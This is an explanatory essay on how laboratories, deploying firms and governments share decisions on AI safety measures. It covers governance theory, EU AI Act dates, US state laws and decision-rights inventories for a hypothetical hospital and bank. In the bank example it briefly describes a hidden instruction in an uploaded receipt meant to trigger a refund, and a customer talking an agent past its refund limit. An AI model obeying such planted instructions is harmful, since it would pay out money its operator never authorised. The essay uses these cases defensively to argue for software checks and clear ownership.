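# Nested decisions on AI safety measures: laboratories, deploying firms and governments

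## The three levels and how their decisions are nested

AI safety measures are the steps people take to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as testing it before release or switching it off. The companies that train AI models decide on some of these measures, and the firms and public bodies that deploy the models decide on others. Governments write rules for both groups, test some models themselves and buy AI systems for their own offices. These decisions are nested in the sense that each group decides within limits the others have helped to set.

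A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model and decides how to release it; developers of the most capable models are usually called laboratories. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. A public authority is a government body that makes or enforces rules, tests models or buys AI systems. These three levels describe roles more than organisations, so a laboratory is a deployer when its engineers write code with its own model. *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach, 2024) uses a finer division, sorting the relevant actors into six levels of decision-making that include the international, the national and the organisational.

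In an invented but ordinary case, doctors at a hospital use an assistant that summarises patients' notes and drafts discharge letters. A laboratory trained the underlying model. A software company built the assistant around it and sells the assistant to the hospital, so both the company and the hospital are deployers. The public authorities involved are a health regulator, a data protection office and a ministry that buys software for state hospitals.

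These people can use five kinds of safety measures. Before release, the laboratory can test the model, for instance by asking it for drug doses and counting the dangerous answers. It can also train the model to refuse some requests. Access limits determine who may use the model or its riskier functions, so a hospital under contract might have access when an anonymous visitor does not. Permissions determine what the assistant may do, such as read the notes of one ward but not alter a prescription. Under human review, a person checks the output before it is used, as when a doctor reads each letter before it goes out.

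The remaining measures apply while the system is in use. Monitoring means checking logs and samples of the system's output. Reporting means telling people elsewhere who can act about a problem someone has noticed, such as a wrong dose in a draft. Withdrawal means taking the system out of service, whether for one ward or for every customer worldwide.

### What makes a decision nested

A decision is nested when its options and payoffs depend partly on decisions at another level. Suppose the hospital wants an assistant that can read prescriptions but never change them. If the software company did not build that setting, the hospital can only buy the product as it is or go without. A rule can also remove options. If the regulator requires a doctor to sign every letter, the hospital must have human review and can decide only how to organise it.

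The effect on payoffs is less visible. Suppose the assistant drafts 50,000 letters a year and a doctor needs two minutes to check each, or about 1,670 hours in total. If one draft in a thousand contains a dangerous error, checking can catch 50 errors a year, which takes about 33 hours of doctors' time per error. If the laboratory has reduced the rate to one in 100,000, the same checking catches one error every two years, which takes more than 3,300 hours per error. These figures are made up, but they show how the laboratory's earlier work can change how much the hospital gains from checking, even though the hospital's options stay the same. A hospital that never sees the laboratory's test results cannot tell which situation it is in.

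The hospital has to obey the law, but it owes its supplier only what the contract contains, and the laboratory cannot order a doctor to read the drafts. The government, the laboratory and the hospital therefore do not form a chain of command, in which orders pass downwards and everyone answers to one superior.

The lower levels also influence the higher ones. An authority that wants to limit a dangerous capability must first find out that a model has it, and much of the evidence is in the laboratory's own test records. Pöhler and colleagues count this imbalance of information, along with undisclosed uses of AI, among the reasons why binding law may not be the most effective tool. The laboratory in turn depends on what customers will buy. If hospitals reject any assistant without usable logs, the laboratory has a reason to build them. A ministry that buys for all hospitals might have enough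 influence to bring this about, while one small hospital would have very little.

Tompkins and Adger (2005) met the same difficulty in climate policy. Their paper, *Defining response capacity to enhance climate change policy*, includes a diagram in which governments' choices reach individuals through institutions and policies. They conceded that the diagram implies that policy leads directly to outcomes, which many theories in political science dispute. Their example of hurricane-resistant window glass suggests one reason why. The glass protects nobody until householders have heard of it, bought it, installed it properly and maintained it. Similarly, a safety setting that the laboratory offers has no effect if the hospital never switches it on.

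In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser treats AI governance as polycentric, meaning that several centres make decisions, their responsibilities overlap, and none has final authority over everything.

### Governments inside governments

The vocabulary of nesting owes much to the study of the European Union. In a 1993 study of the Union's structural policy, the political scientist Gary Marks saw a new political order emerging, as Trein (2022) recounts. Marks called it "a system of continuous negotiation among nested governments at several territorial tiers", by which he meant the supranational, national, regional and local tiers. A town lies inside a region and a region inside a state, but on this account the larger government negotiates with the smaller one and does not simply instruct it.

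Ten years later Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, distinguished two ways of spreading authority. Their Type I consists of general-purpose jurisdictions such as towns, regions and states. Each handles a broad range of tasks and usually lasts for decades, and there are only a few levels. The jurisdictions are nested, so every citizen belongs to exactly one at each level.

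Type II consists of task-specific jurisdictions, each dealing with one problem, such as the water quality of a river, a software standard or a trade dispute. Their territories overlap, their number is unlimited, and they are created and dissolved as demand changes. In the United States, the number of "special districts", local bodies for services such as fire protection, sewerage or cemeteries, rose from 12,340 in 1952 to 35,356 in 2002. Of these, 91 per cent had a single function.

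The hospital is subject to both arrangements. It answers to a city, a region and a state, and its software may also have to meet a technical standard from an international committee that only sets such standards. Hooghe and Marks observe that task-specific bodies generally operate within a framework of general-purpose government, though there is no common blueprint for this. For example, in the early 1980s, 206 California statutes allowed for 55 kinds of special district.

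This flexibility makes coordination harder. When one jurisdiction's policy has good or bad spillovers for another, the two need to coordinate, and every additional party makes agreement more difficult. Hooghe and Marks adopt the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's claim that the costs of negotiating rise exponentially with the number of parties, until they become prohibitive. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can each punish a breach next time, but that threat is weaker in a large group.

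General-purpose governments make coordination easier by being few in number, and task-specific bodies do so by dividing the work so that they seldom affect one another. Such a division seems poorly suited to AI, because the laboratory, the software company and the hospital all make decisions about the same assistant, and a change by any of them alters the problem for the others.

More fundamentally, the theory strictly speaking covers public authorities and applies to laboratories and deploying firms only by analogy. Hooghe and Marks define governance as binding decision-making in the public sphere, but a laboratory's decision to release a model is private, and so, in most cases, is a firm's decision to use it.

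Elinor Ostrom's work comes closer, since the rule-makers in her cases are often the users themselves. She studied common-pool resources, such as irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, that many people use and can ruin by overuse. *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* restates eight principles she first published in 1990. In it, she recalls spending weeks on cases of long-lived and failed systems, looking for the specific rules that made the difference. She could not find any, and settled for more general regularities.

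The eighth principle, nested enterprises, concerns resources that are large or part of something larger. Small units govern their own affairs, and larger institutions govern what happens between them. In Ostrom's example of irrigation, the rules for sharing water among farmers on a single channel may differ from the rules for dividing it among the system's main branches. Farmers on one channel could hardly settle the division among branches by themselves, and a body that oversees the branches has little reason to schedule each farmer's turn.

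Ostrom's seventh principle is that governments should at least minimally recognise users' right to organise. This government decision affects how farmers can change their own rules, even when the officials have never seen the channel the farmers share. If the state recognises the right, the farmers can change their rules by vote. If it does not, anyone who loses a vote can call in outside officials against the group, so the farmers have had to rely almost entirely on unanimity.

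Michael Cox, then a graduate student, coded 33 papers in which other scholars had tested Ostrom's principles. By Ostrom's count, 73 per cent were moderately or highly supportive and only one strongly challenged the principles. This is respectable support for the principles as a set, but it provides little evidence about nesting in particular. Ostrom's farmers also shared a stake in one resource, which the parties to an AI system do not. A patient who receives the wrong dose, for example, has no say in decisions at the laboratory or in the hospital's purchasing office.

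### Water supply in England and Wales

Research on adaptation to climate change offers a useful example of nested decisions. Adger, Arnell and Tompkins (2005) argue in *Successful adaptation to climate change across scales* that individual acts of adaptation "are not autonomous", because regulation, property rights and social norms constrain them. They illustrate this by following public water supply from the national government down to the household.

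The government requires water companies to take climate change seriously and plan for it, but does not specify the details of their plans. It wants a reliable supply and sustainable use across the country. Two regulators add more specific rules. The Environment Agency is responsible for the sustainable use of the water environment and for a reliable supply, while Ofwat, the economic regulator, protects customers' interests and must ensure that the companies stay commercially viable.

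The companies make the practical choices. They can manage their water resources differently or encourage customers to use less. Either way, they have to meet the service standards in their licences and pay their owners an adequate return. Customers decide how much water to use, partly out of concern for the rivers and partly, if they have a meter, because of the price.

Suppose a water company is choosing between more storage and lower demand. More storage costs money, and Ofwat oversees what the company may charge, so a reservoir that suits the Environment Agency's aims could be hard to pay for under Ofwat's. Lower demand is cheaper but, as Adger and colleagues point out, it relies on individual consumers, and a campaign to save water fails if households ignore it. The company's options therefore depend largely on regulators, and part of its payoff depends on households. The supply can still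 run short even if everyone involved does what the rules require.

The hospital is in roughly the same position as the water company. It answers to several authorities with different aims, has a budget to meet, and can encourage but not fully control how its staff behave. For example, a policy of human review protects patients only if doctors read the drafts even when they are tired.

Drawing on the wider literature on decisions across scales, Adger and colleagues warn that the level at which a society handles a problem reflects the interests and power of whoever defined the problem, not the physical risk. This warning applies to AI with little adjustment, so the fact that laboratories or hospitals now make a certain decision is no evidence that they should. Adger and colleagues add that adaptation can sharpen existing conflicts between public and private aims, and that researchers do not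 understand the links between levels of governance well.

The water system has fared badly since. In January 2026, according to The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’*, the government planned to abolish Ofwat and merge the overlapping oversight of four bodies into one regulator. The existing regulators had drawn intense criticism because, under their oversight, companies paid shareholders and ran up debt while infrastructure crumbled and sewage spills soared. The new regulator is to have a chief engineer and carry out hands-on checks, so that firms "are not marking their own homework".

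Ten months later the government had still not introduced its bill. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of members of Parliament, called for a new framework by 2030 and for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies". In its summary of the report, *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), the committee also worried that a regulator working much more closely with the companies might end up serving them.

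Merging the regulators can spare the companies conflicting instructions, but it does not by itself give the new regulator more information about what is happening in the pipes.

### From the law down to the work

Safety research starts with the hazard. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described a hierarchy with the government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff and, at the bottom, a hazardous process. Laws turn into regulations, regulations into company policy, policy into plans and plans into actions. At every step, somebody has to interpret what came from above and add details from local conditions, because a statute can't specify which valve a particular worker should close.

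Information travels back up, as logs and work reports near the bottom and as incident reports and accident analyses higher up. Each level is also under outside pressure from markets, politics or new technology.

Rasmussen argued that nobody can judge these levels one at a time. Where several safeguards protect the same process, one person's margin for error depends on whether other people have let their own safeguards lapse. In one of his examples, a truck carrying dangerous goods went into a ditch beside a narrow road, its tank ruptured, and oil reached a drinking-water supply. His map of the causes includes the snow and the driver's speed, but also the company's transport schedule, tank design regulations, road maintenance and its budget, and national transport policy.

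In Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry, which draws on accidents to supertankers and vehicle ferries, influence runs up the hierarchy as well as down, even though his model looks more like a chain of command than any of the earlier ones. Most of this would be missed by looking only at the formal order of authority. The industry influenced legislators, and shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that set and check technical standards for ships. Owners and societies together failed to inform the legislators adequately. After the depressed market of the 1980s, competition neutralised both the insurers and the national administrations.

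### Where the analogies are weak

The laboratory does not fit easily into these pictures. Its closest equivalent on Rasmussen's map of the road accident is the firm that built the tank, a supplier off to one side. But a tank maker hands over the tank when it sells it, while a laboratory often keeps the model on its own computers and can alter it after the sale. It may also supply the same model to hospitals, banks and schools. Rasmussen wanted researchers to study one type of hazard at a time, from top to bottom, which is difficult with a general-purpose model because its uses can involve several types of hazard. Pöhler and colleagues give the example of path-planning algorithms, which can end up in medical robots, self-driving vehicles or military systems, and conclude that overseeing the development stage alone is not sufficient.

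The three levels also move at different speeds. According to Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*, the government's plan for water gives companies firm funding for five years, indicative commitments for the next five and a view of likely needs over 25. Laboratories release new models within months. Rasmussen had already noticed that technology changes faster than management, and that legislation changes more slowly than either. By his account, American regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate prescriptive rules. If a laboratory replaced its model every six months, at least twelve generations would pass while officials wrote one such rule. Even if an authority works much faster, its test results may describe a model the hospital has stopped using.

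AI is not the only industry in which firms know more than their regulators. Members of Parliament are asking for verification from water companies because the companies know more about their pipes than the regulator does. The problem is probably worse in AI, because an inspector can sample a river without the company's help, while an authority with no access to a model or its test records has little to examine. The laboratory's own knowledge is also limited, since Pöhler and colleagues consider the risks of machine-learning components extremely difficult to assess. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and in AI much of the measurement depends on the firm being controlled.

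He also described an American approach to regulating workplace safety when technology changes quickly. A "general duty clause" requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards but lets them choose how. Critics feared that such rules left too much to the companies, so governments required companies to document how they complied and to disclose the documents to the agency, to local officials and to the people at risk. A duty of this kind does not go out of date with each new model, but it protects the hospital's patients only if someone outside the laboratory can check that the documents are accurate.

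## Listing who decides each safety measure

An inventory of decision rights lists the safety measures for one AI system and who decides each one. A decision right is a recognised power to decide a matter. It can come from a law, a contract, or control of the technical means, such as the only account that can turn a feature off. The inventory can be a simple spreadsheet. Its main use is to reveal measures that everyone assumed someone else was handling.

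Each system needs its own list because the parties differ from one system to another. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, separates systems that a firm builds in-house from systems that use another company's model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A supplier may also build or adapt a system for one customer. A firm that builds in-house makes nearly all the decisions itself, while a firm that uses an API never holds the model and so cannot retrain it. Brown warns that some companies that serve customers directly will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

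### From training to withdrawal

The list of decisions is easiest to follow in the order of the system's life: training, testing, release, terms of access, configuration, daily use, monitoring and withdrawal. The same questions come up at each step: who decides, who can veto the decision, who must be told about it, and who can only ask for something different.

For the hospital's note-summarising assistant, the laboratory decides how to train the model and which requests it should refuse. The hospital can only ask for changes, normally through the software company. The laboratory also chooses the release date and most of the tests. Neither the EU's rules on models nor California's law on laboratories gives officials a general veto before release, though both require the laboratory to disclose certain information.

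The laboratory and the software company both set terms of access, and the laboratory writes its rules for all its customers. The hospital can configure only what the company has built. In daily use, a doctor decides whether to accept a draft. Whoever holds the logs decides what anyone else can monitor. The laboratory, the company and the hospital can each stop the assistant in their own way.

The inventory should also state the basis for each right it lists. Suppose the contract entitles the hospital to 90 days' notice before the software company changes the model, but the company's engineers can change it in a minute. If they switch models tonight, the doctors will be using the new one tomorrow morning. The hospital may be able to use the contract to claim damages or end the agreement, but neither would restore the old model.

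Contracts can also misstate who decides, and an inventory copied from them would repeat the error. Brown gives the example of large technology companies that sell AI as a service and ask customers for permission to use their data to improve the product. The companies' terms may describe them as data processors, which handle personal data on a customer's instructions. In practice they may be controllers, which decide what the data is for and have heavier legal duties.

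Legal rights are harder to enforce when the party they bind is abroad. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer describe most countries as "deployer states", where many firms use powerful models but hardly anyone builds them. Such a state can write rules for foreign laboratories but often cannot reach their staff or assets, so it has a better chance of enforcing rules against local users. Enforcement against a foreign laboratory does sometimes succeed. Brown recounts that Italy's data protection authority stopped OpenAI's ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data until the company had improved its privacy information and its protection of children.

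### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the most detailed legal division of these decisions. Its term for a supplier is "provider", which means anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. The company that built the hospital's assistant is therefore a provider under the Act, although it is a deployer in the broad sense used so far.

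According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, must give information to firms that intend to build the models into their own systems and must have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced or influential models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include threats to safety and loss of control over the model. Hacker and colleagues list attack testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity among these extra duties.

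The Act has a separate annex for the information given to firms that build on a model. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists this information separately from the technical documentation on the model. The software company can therefore insist that the laboratory tell it what the model can and cannot do. The hospital, which only buys the finished assistant, has no such right and depends on what the software company passes on.

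Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as assessing credit, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. Its provider must manage risks, document the AI system, run a quality management system, have the AI system's conformity assessed before sale and monitor it afterwards.

Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Some must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. All providers and deployers, whatever the risk, must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. This duty is weaker than before, when the law expected them to ensure that knowledge was sufficient.

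### The dates after the Omnibus

That change came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, six days before many of them were due to start. Legislators said they postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. The main dates are now as follows.

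| Date | What starts to apply | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | Providers and deployers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | Providers and deployers for the bans, providers for the marking |
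| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers |

The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the start date for models. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus did not change this date.

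Model duties will therefore have applied for 28 months before the high-risk duties begin for listed uses, and for three years before they begin for regulated products. The first gap was one year under the original timetable. In the meantime, a laboratory must describe its model to a company that builds a recruitment tool, but the Act's high-risk rules do not yet require the company to do anything with the description. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection and discrimination, so an inventory made in 2026 has to show which entries depend on those laws.

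Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The inventory should therefore record the date of the first sale. It is harder to say whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption will be short for most systems built on a laboratory's model, because laboratories replace their models often.

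### When a user becomes a provider

A firm can take on a provider's duties unintentionally. According to Hacker and colleagues' summary of Article 25, this happens when a deployer puts its name on an existing high-risk system, significantly modifies one, or uses general-purpose AI for a high-risk activity such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. If the hospital starts using its note summariser to propose diagnoses, it may become a provider even if nobody has changed the code.

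The software company would then stop being the provider of that particular system, but it would have to help the hospital. Under the European Union's amended text, it must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and allow targeted access for testing. Breaches can lead to fines. These duties don't apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital can then have a provider's duties but no right under this article to the documents it needs to fulfil them, so buyers of finished AI products have good reason to check the terms for such a clause.

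A supplier of a model or component, by contrast, must make a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system that sets out the information, technical access and help the provider will get. Both rules belong to the high-risk part of the Act, so firms cannot rely on them until December 2027 at the earliest.

Many firms also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Hacker and colleagues, writing before the Commission published its guidelines, found two ways to read the Act on whether this makes a firm a model provider. On one reading, any fine-tuning does, at least for the firm's own changes. On the other, which they preferred, a firm becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's risks.

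The Commission's position is closer to the second reading. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, it looks for a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) gives an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used for the original model. A firm that uses more than that to modify the model becomes a provider, but its duties cover only the modification. If a laboratory used 30 million hours of processor time, a bank would have to use over 10 million hours of the same kind on its own changes, which hardly any deployer will come near.

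Computing is an imperfect sign of danger, though. Hacker and colleagues criticised an earlier Californian proposal that treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer, because a firm can change a model's risks without spending much. The European threshold has the same defect, since a firm that trains away a model's refusals may need very little computing, yet by their reasoning it should count as a developer. The Commission could still treat such a firm as a developer, because the threshold is only indicative. The guidelines are not binding either, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

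### Who supervises whom in Europe

Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it also supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else. They also supervise some systems that would otherwise fall to the AI Office, including those for critical infrastructure, certain regulated products and some systems that financial institutions provide.

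One model can have several supervisors. The AI Office oversees the laboratory's own chatbot. If a hospital uses that chatbot, a national authority oversees the hospital, because the AI Office can oversee deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. If a software company builds an assistant on the same model, a national authority normally oversees that company.

A national authority that suspects a fault in the laboratory's chatbot can only send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. An inventory would list the national authority in the column for those who can ask, even though it is a regulator and its country's citizens may be using the chatbot.

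### Which level American state laws bind

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The useful way to sort them for an inventory is by who has to act.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large laboratories that develop the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, or face civil penalties. Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can sue a laboratory for up to $1 million if it does not follow its own framework. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

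Under these laws, the state requires the laboratory to have a framework, publish it and keep to it. The laboratory still writes the framework, so it largely decides what level of danger would make it hold a model back. A hospital in Sacramento can read the framework, but SB 53 does not let the hospital choose any of the measures in it.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with private checks on AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and it offered some legal protection to developers who obtained a certificate, so it was aimed mainly at developers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of auditors and rules for their conduct. An inventory under such laws would need an entry for the auditor, who advises or certifies but does not run the system.

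Other state laws apply to deployers. Illinois has acted against employers' use of discriminatory AI in hiring and has banned AI therapy chatbots. California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI agent acted on its own. It does not assign particular measures to anyone, but it gives each party a reason to find out which measures it was responsible for. States and the federal government disagree about how far states may legislate on AI.

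### Usage policies, instructions and cloud contracts

Law leaves most day-to-day decisions open, and private documents settle many of them. A laboratory's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. It works like legislation for everyone who buys access, except that the laboratory writes it alone and can usually revise it. If the policy forbids automatic loan decisions without human review, a bank that wants to use the model for loan decisions must have a person review them, even if national law doesn't require it, or find another supplier.

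Within the policy, the deployer decides what to write in the operator instructions, which the model receives before a customer's first message. For example, the deployer might tell the model to answer only questions about the bank's products. Through training, the laboratory decides how far the model will follow these instructions.

An instruction is a weak technical control because a model sometimes fails to follow it. If the bank writes "never refund more than €50", a persistent customer might persuade the agent to refund €500. The bank's payment software can enforce the limit whatever the model writes, by rejecting any refund from the agent above €50. An inventory that lists both the instruction and the software check as a "refund limit" hides this difference, so it helps to record whether each limit is in the instructions or the software.

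Many deployers rent access to a model from a cloud host rather than buying it from the laboratory. The host runs the model on its own computers and charges by use. It decides where the computers are, how long it keeps records and which versions of the model it offers. It usually passes on the laboratory's usage policy and adds its own terms. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cloud host can revoke access in real time, much as a bank can freeze an account. At Google, the host and the laboratory are the same company.

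The law sometimes dictates what these contracts contain. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of inspection and exit. A bank could probably not get these terms from a very large supplier just by asking. Most deployers outside finance have no comparable law to rely on and have to accept the standard contract.

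### After an open-weight release

All of this assumes that the laboratory or a host keeps the model. In an open-weight release, the laboratory publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy. The laboratory still decides how to train and test the model and whether to publish it, but whoever runs a copy makes nearly every later decision.

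The deployer then chooses which version to run, what to filter and log, and when to withdraw the model. It gains some protection, since nobody can suddenly change its model or cut off access. But if the laboratory finds a dangerous flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and ask people to install it. A licence may forbid certain uses, but a laboratory that cannot see who is running the model will struggle to enforce it. Deployers can also remove safety training, and copies of the altered model can spread just as the original can.

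European legislators took account of this when they drafted the ban on non-consensual sexual images. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them. When people get around the safeguards, the corrections a provider is expected to make under the law depend on how it released the system, and the European Union names open-source release as one factor to consider. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, might be expected to follow up reports of misuse.

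The law can require less of a laboratory after it releases a model because the laboratory can then do less, but the deployer may not be able to take over those tasks. For example, a small clinic that downloads a model gains the right to decide how to monitor it but may have nobody who knows how to do so.

### An inventory for a bank

A hypothetical bank in an EU country has a customer-service agent built on a laboratory's model. The bank reaches the model through a cloud host, which runs it on its own computers, and the laboratory does not see the conversations. The bank's engineers wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to customers' accounts. The agent can read transactions, freeze a card and refund fees of up to €50.

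The bank is both provider and deployer under the AI Act because it built the agent and uses it under its own name. Customer service is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the bank has few duties under the Act beyond telling customers that they are talking to an AI system. Most entries in the table are based on contracts and on who holds the controls. "Unclear" means that two parties each expect the other to decide the measure, and "nobody" in the second column means that no party has taken it on.

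| Measure | Who decides | Who can veto | Who must hear | Who can only ask | What the right rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Laboratory | Nobody | The Commission, if it asks | Bank, host | Technical means |
| Testing the model before release | Laboratory | Nobody | Bank, about abilities and limits | Bank, host | Technical means; law for the information |
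| Terms of access | Laboratory and host | Bank, by not signing | Bank | Customers | Contract |
| The agent's instructions | Bank | Laboratory, through its usage policy | Nobody | Customers | Contract |
| Access to accounts and the €50 limit | Bank | Financial supervisor | Bank's own staff | Customers | Technical means; banking law |
| Telling customers that the agent is AI | Bank, on the wording only | National authority | Customers | Nobody | Law |
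| Passing a customer to a human | Bank | Nobody | Nobody | Customers | Bank's own policy |
| Replacing the model's version | Laboratory and host | Nobody | Bank | Bank | Technical means; contract for the notice |
| Retesting the agent on a new version | Unclear: bank or laboratory | – | – | – | – |
| Resisting instructions hidden in customers' files | Unclear: bank or laboratory | – | – | – | – |
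| Watching conversations for fraud | Unclear: bank or host | – | – | – | – |
| Noticing that the agent has begun to assess credit | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| Correcting past answers after a fault | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| Switching the agent off | Bank; laboratory and host can also cut access | Nobody | Bank's own staff | Customers | Technical means; contract |

The bank can find the unclear entries by asking each party separately who decides each measure. A large laboratory will probably not answer a questionnaire from one bank, but its terms and documentation often contain the answer. If the bank's managers say the laboratory decides on a measure, but the laboratory's terms assign the decision to the customer, neither party has taken responsibility for it.

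Retesting is likely to be missed. The laboratory tests each new version on general tasks and tells customers to check their own uses. The bank's managers see the published results and assume the new version is safe. Both have a reasonable view of their own part, but nobody has tried the new version on the bank's own test conversations, such as one in which an angry customer asks for the same refund five times. The bank can easily fix this by naming an employee to run those conversations before the new version goes live and asking the host for enough notice to do so.

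Responsibility for hidden instructions is harder to assign, because both the laboratory and the bank can guard against them. A customer might upload a receipt that contains a hidden instruction to approve a refund. The laboratory can train the model to ignore such instructions, though it will sometimes still follow them. The bank can write its software so that no uploaded file leads to a refund without an employee's approval. The inventory should list the training and the approval rule as separate entries, since a shared entry could lead each side to rely on the other.

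The confusion over fraud comes from the term "abuse monitoring". The host advertises it, and the bank assumes it covers customers who trick the agent out of money. But the host's filter may look only for things such as threats or requests for weapons, and it has no information about what a normal refund looks like at this bank.

The measures that nobody decides are easier to miss, because no document mentions them. Suppose the bank's product team lets the agent tell customers whether they qualify for a larger overdraft. That could count as assessing their credit, which will be a high-risk use from December 2027. The bank would then have to meet a high-risk provider's duties and make written agreements with its suppliers on information and technical access. But the product team sees the feature as a small convenience, and the legal department approved the agent before the feature existed.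 Somebody has to check what the agent does now against what it did at the last legal review.

For a similar reason, no one is responsible for past answers. If the agent has been quoting the wrong fee since March and an engineer corrects it in June, the correction covers only conversations from June onwards. The complaints department will help customers who complain, but the bank won't tell the others about the error unless it has kept the logs and assigned someone to review them.

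## Checking what each level can see and do

An inventory such as the bank's lists who decides each measure, but that person may lack the capacity to do the job. Capacity has five parts: information, expertise, authority, time and money. The employee who retests the bank's agent, for example, has to know that the model has changed, know how to design a test, have permission to hold the new version back, and have enough time and money to finish before the switch.

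A shortage of one part can waste the others. A hospital may employ excellent pharmacists and pay for their time, but they cannot examine drafts that the software company never logged. It makes sense to test each part separately, using evidence of what has happened, since a policy only describes what should happen. The table applies these tests to the hospital's note-summarising assistant.

| Part of capacity | What the hospital's policy might state | Evidence that would test it |
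|---|---|---|
| Information | "We monitor the assistant's output" | Staff retrieve last Tuesday's drafts and the model version behind each one |
| Expertise | "Trained clinicians review every letter" | Someone plants known errors in a set of drafts and counts how many the doctors catch |
| Authority | "The safety lead approves every update" | Records of an update that the safety lead delayed or refused |
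| Time | "Doctors check letters thoroughly" | Hours on the rota for checking, divided by the number of letters |
| Money | "Safety has our full support" | A budget for testing, and invoices paid from it |

The time test is simple arithmetic. If the rota allows 600 hours a year for checking 50,000 letters, doctors have 43 seconds for each letter instead of the two minutes they need, and they will sign many letters without checking them properly.

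Planting errors takes more care, because someone has to remove them before the letters go out and a small trial gives an imprecise answer. If doctors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53 to 67 per cent.

Authority is hard to judge from records alone. A safety lead who has never refused an update may lack the authority to refuse one, or may have seen only good updates. The hospital can find out by holding a rehearsal in which a manager gives the safety lead invented bad results and everyone sees whether the update goes ahead anyway.

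### What laboratories have put in writing

Outsiders can rarely run tests like these inside a laboratory, but they can read its safety framework, the published document that explains which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

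The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving a firm commitment a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each area, and others then checked the scores for consistency.

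The scores were low. Anthropic scored 34 per cent overall, OpenAI 33, G42 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. The other seven companies scored 18 per cent or less, with Cohere last at 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because few young industries would do well when measured against nuclear engineering practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most of these companies could triple their scores, or nearly so, by adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

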